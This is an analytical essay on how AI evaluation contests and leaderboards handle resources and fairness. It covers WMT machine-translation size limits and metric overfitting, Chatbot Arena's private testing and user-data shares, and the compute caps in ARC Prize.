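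They also write that they did not restrict training data in either track, which is hard to reconcile with the last condition. WMT's (2026) rules for the following year are clearer. Entrants may use any data and any models, provided they can legally release the result for non-commercial use. In both years, teams could distil a larger model into a small one, because only the final model had to meet the size limit.

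The 2026 rules also explain how to count parameters. If a team combines several models, their sizes add up. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text, counts at its full size. For example, one of Tencent's newer translation models would be too large at 30 billion parameters, even though it uses only 3 billion at a time.

At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 20 billion parameters takes up about 40 gigabytes and fits on one data-centre GPU. The limit therefore roughly equalises the compute needed to run the finished model once, but not how often a team runs it. In 2025, eleven teams generated many translations of the same text and kept the one most similar to the others, which multiplies inference compute without adding parameters. The rules also don't limit private data, staff, tuning trials or the size of the model used for distillation.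 They don't require everyone to start from the same model, although one track of WMT's separate model compression task does, according to Gowda (2026).

Losing teams benefit when the winner publishes its model's parameters. WMT recommended Tencent's 2025 model to entrants in 2026 and linked to a tutorial on adapting it. This arrangement is close to the "public track" that Nissim and colleagues proposed in 2017.

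### How a small Tencent model fared in 2025

Thirty-six teams entered in 2025. The organisers added 24 systems, including commercial language models and online translation services. This made 60 systems, too many for human judges to score, so the organisers aimed to have the judges score 18 in each language pair. They first picked the eight constrained systems with the best automatic scores, then filled the remaining places with the next best systems from either track.

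The automatic ranking normally combined five scores. Two came from language models acting as judges, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Command A from the Canadian company Cohere. The other three came from smaller models trained to imitate human ratings. The organisers put each score on a common scale:

scaled score = (system's average − median) / (best − 25th percentile)

If the median system averages 80, the best 90 and the system at the 25th percentile 70, a system that averages 85 gets 5/20, or 0.25. The formula leaves out the worst system, so one very poor entry can't compress the differences between the others. The organisers then averaged the five scaled scores.

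Tencent's 7-billion-parameter entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in this ranking in every language pair but one. Human judges rated it considerably lower than the leading systems. They marked the errors in each translation and, in most pairs, also gave the translation a score from 0 to 100. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won in 14 of the 16 language pairs they judged. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best constrained system, reaching the top group of its track in 10 pairs. Its best overall result was a rank range from first to third, in English to Korean.

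The organisers had warned of something like this in August 2025, when their *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* pointed out that automatic scores may favour teams that use such scores to choose among several translations. Kocmi and colleagues don't list that technique for Shy-hunyuan-MT, but they do list preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse translations. If the pairs are ranked by an automatic metric, the model learns to score well on that metric. This would explain the drop, but nobody has shown that it was the cause.

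Some entrants went further and trained their systems directly on one of the metrics used in the automatic ranking. A team can score its own translations with a public metric as often as its computing budget allows, much as if the ImageNet test server had no submission limit. Human judges are much harder to optimise against because a team can't have them score nearly as many translations before the deadline.

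Judges' scores are not perfectly reliable. When judges scored the same translations, the correlation between their scores ranged from 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic to 0.17 for English to Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, and was only 0.23 for English to Chinese. Algharb, an entry built on an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, took sole first place in English to Chinese. Because the judges agreed so little on that pair, a small lead there is weaker evidence of a better system than it would be in Egyptian Arabic.

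Large models still fell short in some languages. In English-to-Maasai translation, the best system averaged 11.5 points out of 100. In English-to-Icelandic, a human translation scored 20 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What the translations cost

The organisers published what it cost to translate the main test set with each language model they added. These are some of the figures (a token is a word or part of a word):

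| Model | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.4 million | $250.80 |
| Claude 4 | 3.5 million | $60.40 |
| Command A | 3.0 million | $35.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5 million | $31.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million | $6.60 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.4 million | $2.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.1 million | $1.20 |
| Command R7B | 3.9 million | $0.70 |

Gemini cost about eight times as much as GPT-4.1 and 100 times as much as Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Much of this cost came from reasoning, the text a model generates before answering. The organisers left reasoning on for Gemini but turned it off for Qwen3-235B, where it might have caused errors in collecting the translations. Gemini, the winner, therefore used far more inference compute than its rivals, and the results don't show how much of its lead came from the extra compute.

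Even so, almost any university can afford $250 for the whole test set. The company that trained a model has already paid for the training, and customers pay only for their own use, so a team that could never build Gemini can still enter a contest with it. At least one entrant did something similar in 2025. Erlendur, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came third or fourth in English-to-Icelandic translation.

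The judging probably cost much more. Judges spent about 2,100 hours on 14 of the language pairs, going by the average times that Kocmi and colleagues report.

### New rules for 2026

In 2026 the organisers stopped using automatic scores to decide which systems would get human evaluation. They planned to have people score every entry except obviously broken ones, and they published no preliminary automatic ranking. If there were too many entries, they would drop the worst unconstrained ones and keep every constrained one. This protects small teams whose good translations get low automatic scores.

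The evaluation used dynamic sampling to keep it affordable. According to the call for WMT's evaluation task (WMT, 2026), judges see fewer and fewer translations from a system that is doing badly. The evaluation was also contrastive, meaning that judges compared systems instead of scoring each one in isolation.

Entrants had two weeks, from 18 June to 2 July, to translate the test documents in up to 23 language directions. Each document came with instructions, such as using a formal tone or keeping a web page's formatting, and judges counted failing to follow them as an error. General-purpose language models can usually follow such instructions without special training, which may have helped teams that rented one.

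### An academic entry made from two commercial models

In 2026 the University of Amsterdam's team, UvA-MT, was able to enter the unconstrained track in all 23 directions without training anything. It used two commercial models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The year before, it had fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes the method used in 2026.

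1. Gemini translates a document, then receives its own translation back with a request to improve it. It does this seven times, which gives eight versions.
2. GPT-5.4 does the same, which gives eight more.
3. Gemini compares every pair of versions within each group of eight. It judges each pair twice, with the order reversed, because language models tend to favour a translation for its position.
4. The version with the best record of wins and losses in each group goes forward. Gemini compares each of these two winners with all eight versions from the other group, again in both orders.
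5. The winner with the better overall record becomes the entry's translation.

Eight versions make 28 pairs, so judging two groups in both orders takes 2 × 28 × 2 = 112 calls to the model. In the final round, each winner meets eight opponents in both orders, for a total of 32 calls. This counts the match between the two winners twice, so the team needs only 30. The total is 142 judging calls per pool of 16 translations, compared with 240 for a full tournament.

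The team chose this method after testing it on translations that people had scored at WMT25. For each text, the judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, ranked eight translations by different systems. On English to Russian, it picked the translation with the best human score 36% of the time, while no automatic metric with a usable figure exceeded 17.5%. On English to Chinese, it did so only 20.2% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the best metric and 12.5% for a random choice. Gemini's full rankings agreed with people's much better than the metrics' did in both languages, but it often failed to pick the single best translation. Choosing among successive drafts by one model may be harder still, because they differ less.

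Sixteen translations of the WMT25 test set would have cost about $500 at GPT-4.1's 2025 price, not counting the cost of judging them. The models and documents were different in 2026, so this is only a rough estimate of that year's cost. A funded laboratory could probably pay it, but a student working alone might not be able to.

### Small models with large teachers

Yandex, a Russian technology company, took almost the opposite approach. The title of its paper in the conference programme, Machine Translate's *WMT26*, refers to adapting a model with 235 billion parameters to translation and then using hard-label distillation to produce one with 8 billion. In this method, the large model (the "teacher") translates many texts, and the small one (the "student") trains on these translations as if they were correct.

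The student is about one twenty-ninth the size of the teacher. At two bytes per parameter, the student's parameters take up about 16 gigabytes and the teacher's about 470, which is more than five 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. Training the teacher takes several times as much memory and can require a cluster.

A small laboratory could instead pay to use an existing model as its teacher. At the price the organisers paid for Qwen3-235B, 100 million tokens of translations would cost about $75. But Qwen3-235B is a general-purpose model, whereas Yandex first trained its teacher for translation. The expensive part of the method is therefore training a better teacher, which the size limit does not restrict.

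Lumen, from the Qwen group at Alibaba, used on-policy distillation, according to the title of its paper, *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026). In this method, a student model generates translations and is trained on a teacher model's assessment of them, so the teacher can correct mistakes the student actually makes.

Other teams can benefit from such work if they can download the finished model, as they can with foksly's *8B submission to the WMT26 General MT task*, a constrained entry that translates English into languages including Russian, Belarusian and Kazakh. Next year they can start from its parameters without paying for a teacher model, though they don't get the teacher.

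### What human judges preferred in 2026

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculates the results for 16 language pairs from the judgments that WMT released. The team, which had its own entry, compared its translations with those of six leading systems on the same passages. The approximate scores below are based on the gaps the team found. The official ranking is in the organisers' findings paper, *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*, and may average the judgments differently.

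| System | What it is | Approximate score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google's commercial model | 82.7 |
| Wayfinder | Agents that combine and check translations | 82.6 |
| TRIVE | An agent that combines and verifies translations | 82.6 |
| Lumen | Alibaba's distilled model | 82.4 |
| UvA-MT | The University of Amsterdam's entry | 80.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's commercial model | 80.2 |

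The average for Kanojia and colleagues' own entry has a margin of error of about 0.6 points. If the margins for the others are similar, the top four are practically tied, but the gap of nearly two points between them and the next entry is probably real.

Lumen did about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that a distilled model can come close to the best commercial ones. The Amsterdam team did slightly better than GPT-5.5 and about two points worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it used older or cheaper models from the same two companies. Measuring how much its 142 comparisons added would require human scores for a single translation by each model it rented.

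The ranking also depends on whether scores are averaged over passages or over documents. Judges saw each spoken document as one passage, while a software document could contain up to 37. Spoken documents therefore make up about 20% of the passages in Kanojia and colleagues' entry but 66% of its documents. The entry ranks 13th of 44 when passages count equally and 20th when documents do. Averaging by document also moves machine translations corrected by people from eighth to second. Translations that people wrote from scratch rank first either way, though they exist for only some of the language pairs.

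The 2026 results confirm that automatic metrics are a poor substitute for judges at this level. Kanojia and colleagues had selected most of their translations with MetricX, a metric developed at Google. It rated TranslateGemma, Google's free translation model, above both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the translations the team selected, judges gave those from TranslateGemma an average of 54.1 and those from an earlier Tencent model with 7 billion parameters 52.8. Those from Gemini and GPT-5.5 averaged 80.9 and 79.0. Rival systems did almost equally well on both groups of documents, so the gap was not due to one group being harder to translate.

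*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes another metric, which gave the human translations written from scratch an average rank of 13.3, although human judges ranked them first.

Tencent has since built better models, but their results on the WMT26 documents come only from automatic judges. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by the company's Hunyuan team, compares the models with newer commercial systems on 20 of the language pairs. Under Tencent's own scoring method, its 7-billion-parameter model scores 81.7 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 87.1. Under a second method with a different judge, the Tencent model is slightly ahead, 79.8 to 79.2. Given what happened to Shy-hunyuan-MT, neither comparison is good evidence of what people would prefer.

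### Who counts as academic

These entries make it hard to use "academic" and "industry" as labels for the resources behind a system. UvA-MT came from university researchers in Amsterdam, but Google and OpenAI trained the models that wrote and judged its translations. A high ranking for UvA-MT is therefore evidence about its way of using commercial models, not evidence that a university can match the companies that build them. Tencent's 2025 entry came from a very large company, but anyone with a suitable graphics card can run it.

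Tencent's system is also easier to reproduce than the Amsterdam team's. Other researchers can keep a copy of Tencent's model and get the same translations years later, while Google or OpenAI may change or withdraw the models the Amsterdam team paid to use. Kanojia and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in the parts of their work that used closed models.

Teams also differ in size. The 2026 programme lists 23 authors for Cohere's entry and one author for each of three others. One of these three, by Flammie Pirinen, used dictionaries and hand-written rules and needed no large model, rented or trained. The number of authors is a crude measure of labour, but it shows a difference in staffing that parameter counts and employers' names do not.

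WMT's tracks don't classify entrants as industry or academic. A company can enter the constrained track with a small, published model, but a university that rents a large, closed one cannot. This rule makes sense if the purpose is to find systems that other groups can run and improve. It is much less useful for finding out which team did the most with limited means, because a constrained entrant may have used a large cluster.

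### Companies as organisers and judges

Companies also help run and pay for the contest. The WMT25 findings paper has 29 authors, 12 of whom worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft and Cohere. For 2026, WMT thanks 15 organisations, eight of them companies, for sponsoring translations and human judging. The eight include Google, Cohere and Tencent, which all develop translation systems or language models that can compete in the task.

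Tom Kocmi of Cohere is WMT's contact for the 2026 task and the first author of both its findings paper and *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes Cohere's entry. Two other organisers entered a system from their company, Dubformer. In all, eight of the 31 people who wrote the findings paper also co-wrote a paper on an entry to the same task.

Organisers choose the document types, the instructions and the judging method, so an organiser who also enters could prepare better than an outsider. The rules on the task's website set no special conditions for such entries. There is no evidence that anyone has misused this position, but a rival would find it hard to check whether someone had.

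The conflict extends beyond industry. The eight include Ondřej Bojar of Charles University in Prague, Steinþór Steingrímsson of the Árni Magnússon Institute in Iceland and Christof Monz, a co-author of the Amsterdam entry. People who know enough about machine translation to run the contest often want to enter it too.

In 2025 some organisations supplied judges for contests that included their own systems. Cohere's employees judged English to Italian, Charles University's annotators judged three language pairs involving Czech, and the Árni Magnússon Institute's annotators judged English to Icelandic. The published results give little sign of favouritism. Cohere's systems got their best places in Egyptian Arabic, Czech and Maasai, where other organisations supplied the judges. The institute's own entry came 11th in Icelandic, and one of Charles University's came 16th in English to Czech. Gemini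 won almost everywhere, although no Google employees appear among the judges.

The 2025 automatic ranking was more awkward because it used Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as judges while both models were also competing. The ranking helped decide which systems people would score. Kanojia and colleagues cite research showing that language models rate their own output higher than equally good output from others. The organisers removed most of this problem in 2026 by sending nearly every system to human judges.

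Without sponsors, WMT would struggle to pay for thousands of hours of skilled judging, and small teams would lose the part of the contest that is hardest for a rich rival to optimise against. Unlike OpenAI's arrangement at FrontierMath, the sponsorship comes from many organisations, and WMT publishes its individual judgments so that outsiders can recalculate the results. But recalculating can't show whether one sponsor's judges scored its system too generously. To check that, the organisers would need a second, unrelated group to score some of the same translations.

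## Private testing and user data at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, the best-known public leaderboard for chatbots, relies on volunteers who visit its website, whereas WMT pays people to judge translations. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley and other universities launched it in May 2023, and it has since become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few large companies had privately tested many versions of their models on the site and received most of its users' questions. The site's operators dispute several of the paper's figures. Neither side is neutral, since the operators are defending their own site and many of the paper's contributors work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

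### How votes become ratings

A visitor types a question, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The operators call each comparison a battle. They can't simply count wins, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would rank too high. Instead they use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that finds the ratings that best fit all the votes together. On the site's scale:

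chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Suppose A wins 64 of 100 battles against B, and B wins 64 of 100 against C. A 64% chance of winning corresponds to a gap of 100 points, so A's rating is about 100 points above B's and 200 above C's. The formula then predicts that A would beat C about 76% of the time, even if the two have never battled.

A model's rating has a standard error of about 347/√n points after n votes against opponents of similar strength. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

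### Who tested models in private

The operators let developers test unreleased models under code names but don't publish the data from these battles. To find such models, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the models to identify themselves. If a model's answers consistently named a company, they attributed the model to that company. For each developer, the last column below gives the largest share of one day's battles in which a single one of its models appeared.

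| Developer | Private text models found | Highest daily share |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 17.9% |
| Google | 10 | 34.2% |
| Amazon | 7 | 16.4% |
| Cohere | 4 | 10.9% |
| OpenAI | 2 | 34.0% |
| xAI | 1 | 22.0% |
| Reka | 1 | 3.3% |
| Allen Institute for AI | 0 | 3.4% |

Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, had 16 more private models on the site's separate leaderboard for images. Cohere had tested no private models before the four that were part of the study. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories, although the answers from 14 models did not reveal who had made them. Asking a model about its origins is also an imperfect test, because answers from some of the site's own experimental systems identified them as ChatGPT.

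The daily shares are rough because the team saw only 100 to 200 battles a day. OpenAI's 34% comes from 34 of 100 battles on the day after it launched GPT-4.5, and the site shows new models more often. Picking each developer's highest figure also favours companies with many models, which is another case of best-of-N selection. But the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 32B was also new that March and appeared in only 5 of 151 battles, a tenfold gap that neither chance nor novelty easily explains. DeepSeek-V3 and Microsoft's Phi-4, which are also freely downloadable, each reached about 13%.

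### Who received the users' questions

Each battle sends the user's question to two models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can keep every question the model receives. If someone else hosts the model, its developer may have to ask Chatbot Arena for data, and at the time could get at most 20% of the model's battles.

Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from the number of battles its models had appeared in. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8%, which was 68 times the combined share of the Allen Institute, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley. These figures show how much data each developer could have collected, not how much it kept or used.

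A company can collect a larger share of Chatbot Arena users' questions by entering more models. When Cohere went from one private variant to three, its share rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Private testing therefore gives a company training data, written by unpaid users, as well as scores.

The operators also affect these shares when they retire models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by March and April 2025, though the operators had listed only 47 as retired. They call all 205 removals silent, but their percentages imply that only about 167 were unannounced and that the rest were among the listed models. About half of all proprietary models disappeared without notice, compared with about 87% of open ones. With announced removals included, the figures are much closer, at 80% and 88–89%.

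Removing models can also distort the ratings of those that remain. A retired model keeps its old results, which may no longer reflect how it would compare with its rivals because users' questions change over time. For example, the share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. When Singh and colleagues simulated four models, retiring one halfway through changed the order of the others. However, they gave the models extreme strengths and weaknesses (one beat another 90% of the time on one task and 20% on the other), so the simulation shows that the problem can occur but not how large it is on the real site.

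### What the data are worth

To estimate how much Arena data could help a developer, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Each copy had the same amount of training, but Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site's users. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

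| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this equals a rise of about 200 rating points against that one opponent, if human voters agreed with GPT-4o. Arena data did not improve scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and may have lowered them slightly.

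The operators object that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result isn't evidence of how models would rate on the live site. Singh and colleagues reply in the paper that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with the site's ranking. But that correlation is for models in general and may not hold for a model trained to do well on this kind of question. The experiment shows that Arena data can greatly improve results on similar questions, but not how many places a company would gain on the leaderboard.

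The evidence that the gain is specific to Arena is also weak, because it rests on only one other benchmark, MMLU, which tests knowledge that a model mostly acquires before this stage of training. Another test of open-ended conversation would have been a better check.

Fresh questions from users make a test harder to memorise, but many users ask the same things. Among 197,217 conversations that Cohere received through the site, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. A developer with one month's questions therefore has a small part of the next month's test and a good idea of what the rest will be like.

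### How much the best of many variants gains

A company that tests ten variants and releases the highest scorer can gain through luck, by finding a better model, or both.

If all ten variants are equally good, luck alone will make the highest rating about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, as with repeated training runs. The excess is about 10 points if each variant has 3,000 votes, or 17 points if each has 1,000. With 27 variants and 3,000 votes each, it is about 13 points.

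Small score differences can change a model's rank. Cohere entered two identical copies of its Aya Vision 8B model without telling the operators. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The difference was well within the margin of error, so it was probably luck. But a company that published only the higher score would still have ranked above those four models.

Variants usually differ in quality too. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value Singh and colleagues use as an illustration. With 3,000 votes each, the measured ratings will have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21 points. The highest-rated of ten variants will score about 32 points above the average. About 29 of those points will come from the variant being better and only 3 from luck.

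Cohere also tested two versions of Aya Vision 32B, both of which had done well in its internal tests. One scored 1,059 and the other 1,097, with nine models between them. The difference is a little over two standard errors, so some of it is probably real. A team that could afford to build only one version would have had to guess which voters would prefer.

If the operators count only votes cast after release, the bias from luck disappears. If they add 3,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones, an average bias of 10 points falls to 5. But the 29 points gained by choosing a better model remain however many people vote. Companies that can build and test many variants therefore have a real advantage, although the variant that wins the most Arena votes may not be the most useful one.

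### Llama 4

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard. Users were puzzled because they found it worse than some lower-ranked models. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that the ranked version was apparently "optimized for conversationality" and slightly different from the version Meta had released to the public.

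The operators confirmed that Meta had customised the ranked model to suit human preferences. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), they said that Meta should have made this clearer and that its interpretation of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". They published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to rank the released version as well.

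The site's policy at the time, set out by its then operator LMSYS (2024), allowed only publicly available models on the leaderboard. The customised version should not have been ranked under that wording. However, Meta had put "Experimental" in its name, so the operators who listed it were partly responsible for the mistake.

The ranking misled readers even if every vote was honest, because readers could not use the model that received the score. Nobody has published the scores of Meta's 27 private text models, so outsiders cannot tell how much the company gained by choosing among them.

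### The operators' reply

Arena disputed the paper's claim that private testing could raise a score by 100 points or more. That figure came from a simulation, and Arena pointed out that it depended almost entirely on how much the researchers had assumed the variants differ. Arena estimated that luck adds about 11 points to the score of the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The standard error given earlier implies about 14, so the two sides roughly agree about luck. Singh and colleagues have since reduced their estimate to about 50 points for 20 variants, although a summary in the paper still gives 100 points for ten. Luck alone can't add 100 points, but nobody outside the companies knows how much their variants differ.

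The operators don't see a gain from choosing a better model as a problem. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, says "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". This is reasonable if every developer can get this help and readers know how many variants each one tested. A company with more compute and staff can still build more variants, just as it can run more tuning trials elsewhere.

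The operators also said that their policy prevents companies from reporting just their highest score, because the site publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. This answer disappointed Willison. A company can test dozens of models, release the one with the highest score and leave the other scores unpublished, so the rule does not prevent selection. Luck in private testing could also carry over into the public score because, by the operators' own account, they had until then listed a model once it had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing.

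On two other points, the operators were right about the numbers but the disagreement was mostly about wording:

- They said that the scores of Cohere's identical models differed by no more than chance would explain. This is correct, but it doesn't stop a company from benefiting from such differences.
- They said that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, not 8.8%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues' own estimates for open-weight and open-source models, 29.7% and 8.9%, add up to nearly the same total as the operators'.

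The most important dispute is whether private testing was open to everyone. The operators said their policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. LMSYS's policy described anonymous tests of unreleased models but omitted that a company could test several variants of one model at once. The operators promised in their reply to state this explicitly in future. Singh and colleagues are therefore right that an important part of the policy was unwritten.

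This does not prove that the operators favoured large companies. The operators say they helped Cohere test nine models from January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. But the comparison leaves out Meta, for which Singh and colleagues found 43 private models across both leaderboards. Cohere also began testing only after asking the operators about the practice. There is no record of a university asking for private tests and being refused. Universities may not have known that they could test many variants, or may not have had many to test.

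The operators said they show the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. This is a sensible way to run a chatbot website, but it also gives more user questions to companies that are already ahead.

LMArena also argued that private testing benefits users by letting the public try new models early and influence their development. Users do get free access to models that nobody else can try, and companies learn which answers people prefer. It is harder to tell whether the released models are better as a result. Llama 4 is a reason to doubt it, because the version voters liked was not the one Meta released.

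### The rules since 2025

The operators made several changes within months. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, from mid-2025, says that all developers may test multiple variants before release. It also introduced a public list of retired models and promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard. In September 2025, the site began labeling a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until the model had enough fresh votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

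The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps most of these changes. It also has a rule that would cover a case like Llama 4. A company that wants a score published before the model's full release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until Arena can retest it.

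Singh and colleagues had made five main recommendations, and Arena has adopted only some of them:

| Recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private variants | No. Developers receive them privately |
| Set a public limit, such as three variants at a time | No fixed limit, only the system's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
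| Choose models for battles more fairly | "Typically uniform", with exceptions |
| List every retired model | Yes |

Arena's stated exceptions to uniform sampling have become vaguer. The 30 April version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) said that new and leading models might appear more often. The current version mentions only adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". Arena corrects the ratings for unequal sampling, but developers still receive unequal amounts of data.

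The rule on preliminary scores is also less exact than the operators' original proposal, which would have required 2,000 fresh votes whenever a company tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule is stricter in that it covers every privately tested model, but it requires only "enough" fresh votes and does not specify that Arena discards the old ones. Arena has sometimes gone further. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, but gave no reason in the changelog.

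Private models can still take up much of the site's traffic. At least one model in every battle must be public, but only 20% of battles have to be between two public models. Arena also gives developers conversation data from their private tests to help them improve their models. Arena no longer promises to publish every leaderboard vote, and its policy mentions only "a fraction of the data".

In May 2026 Arena found another small advantage for companies with several models on the site. Arena had begun turning some ordinary chats into battles, and a model did better when the earlier answers in the chat came from its own company's models. Arena now corrects the ratings for this.

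### From university project to company

In 2024 the site's only funding was gifts of money, cloud computing credits and free access to models, which LMSYS said had "no strings attached". The operators formed a company in April 2025, shortly before Singh and colleagues published their paper. According to Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026. The University of California's investment office was one of the two lead investors. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Arena raised another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

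Arena earns its money from paid evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported in June that they were bringing in $100 million a year, up from $30 million in January. The AI developers on the leaderboard are obvious customers for these evaluations, which gives Arena a financial reason to keep them satisfied. There is no evidence that paying has improved any company's rank. But as at FrontierMath, outsiders can't check everything a developer receives, because Arena does not publish how many private variants each company tests or how those variants score.

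## Contests with a compute limit at evaluation: ARC Prize and the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

ARC Prize and the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize give every entry the same hardware and time limit, whereas Chatbot Arena doesn't limit how much compute a company uses to answer a question. Entrants submit a program that runs offline on machines the organisers control, so no team can buy more inference compute than another. Even so, teams from NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, won both the 2025 ARC Prize and the second AIMO progress prize.

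### Twelve hours on four GPUs

ARC Prize is a yearly contest on Kaggle. It uses ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019 to measure how well a system copes with unfamiliar problems. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. It gets two attempts, and every cell must be right. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, is harder for machines, but Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that at least two people without special training solved each puzzle.

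Under the current limits, described in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026), an entry has at most 12 hours to attempt 240 hidden puzzles, an average of three minutes each. It runs without an internet connection on four NVIDIA L4 GPUs with 24 gigabytes of memory each. Contestants in 2025 also had four L4s, twice the compute of the year before. ARC Prize (2025) valued the 2025 compute at about $50, which is roughly 21 cents per puzzle.

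The internet ban excludes models such as GPT and Claude, which run only on their owners' servers. Entrants therefore have to train their own model or start from an open-weight one. To win a prize, they must also publish their code before they learn their official score.

As in other Kaggle contests, half of the hidden puzzles (called semi-private) determine the standings during the contest, and the other half (called private) determine the prizes. The split matters because the same program can score differently on each run. When Nguyen and Trinh, who entered from a university in Hanoi, ran the same system repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 1.94 points.

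Entrants must also plan how to use the limited time. Nguyen and Trinh calculate that a model with 27 billion parameters can write about 21 million tokens in 12 hours on this hardware, or 62,000 for each grid it has to complete. That is enough for one long attempt at every grid but not two.

### Capped and uncapped scores in 2025

ARC Prize lists commercial models on a separate leaderboard that doesn't limit hardware or internet access. In December 2024 it reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on the first version of the test, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. In that year's contest, which limited compute, a team called MindsAI had the highest score on the private puzzles, 55.5%, but could not win a prize because it did not publish its code. The ARChitects won first prize with 53.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* now shows the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all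 at 98.5% on the first version of the test.

On ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams. These figures, from Chollet and colleagues and from the results that ARC Prize (2025) announced that December, compare the winner with commercial systems of the time:

| System | Limits | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC (NVIDIA), contest winner | Capped | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Uncapped | 31% | $0.81 |
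| Claude Opus 4.5 | Uncapped | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with software by the company Poetiq | Uncapped | 54% | $31 |

The two Gemini entries are the most informative pair because they use the same underlying model. Poetiq's software makes the model propose answers, check them and try again, which added 23 points and multiplied the cost by 38.

The comparison between NVARC and the commercial systems is rougher because NVARC's score comes from the private puzzles and the others come from the semi-private ones. On the semi-private puzzles, Nguyen and Trinh measured an average of about 29% for the model that NVARC released, which is close to Gemini 3 Pro's score at about a quarter of the price. The costs are also not directly comparable, because a commercial price can include the provider's profit and some of its training costs, while NVARC's 20 cents covers only the machines that ran the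 finished program.

### The 2026 results

The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in one year. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won under the name Fields Model and that four teams passed 85%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 has the highest score on the uncapped leaderboard, 95.8%. The best uncapped system led the contest winner by 30 points in 2025 and leads by less than five now, although a lead over a score of 91.25% can't exceed 8.75 points.

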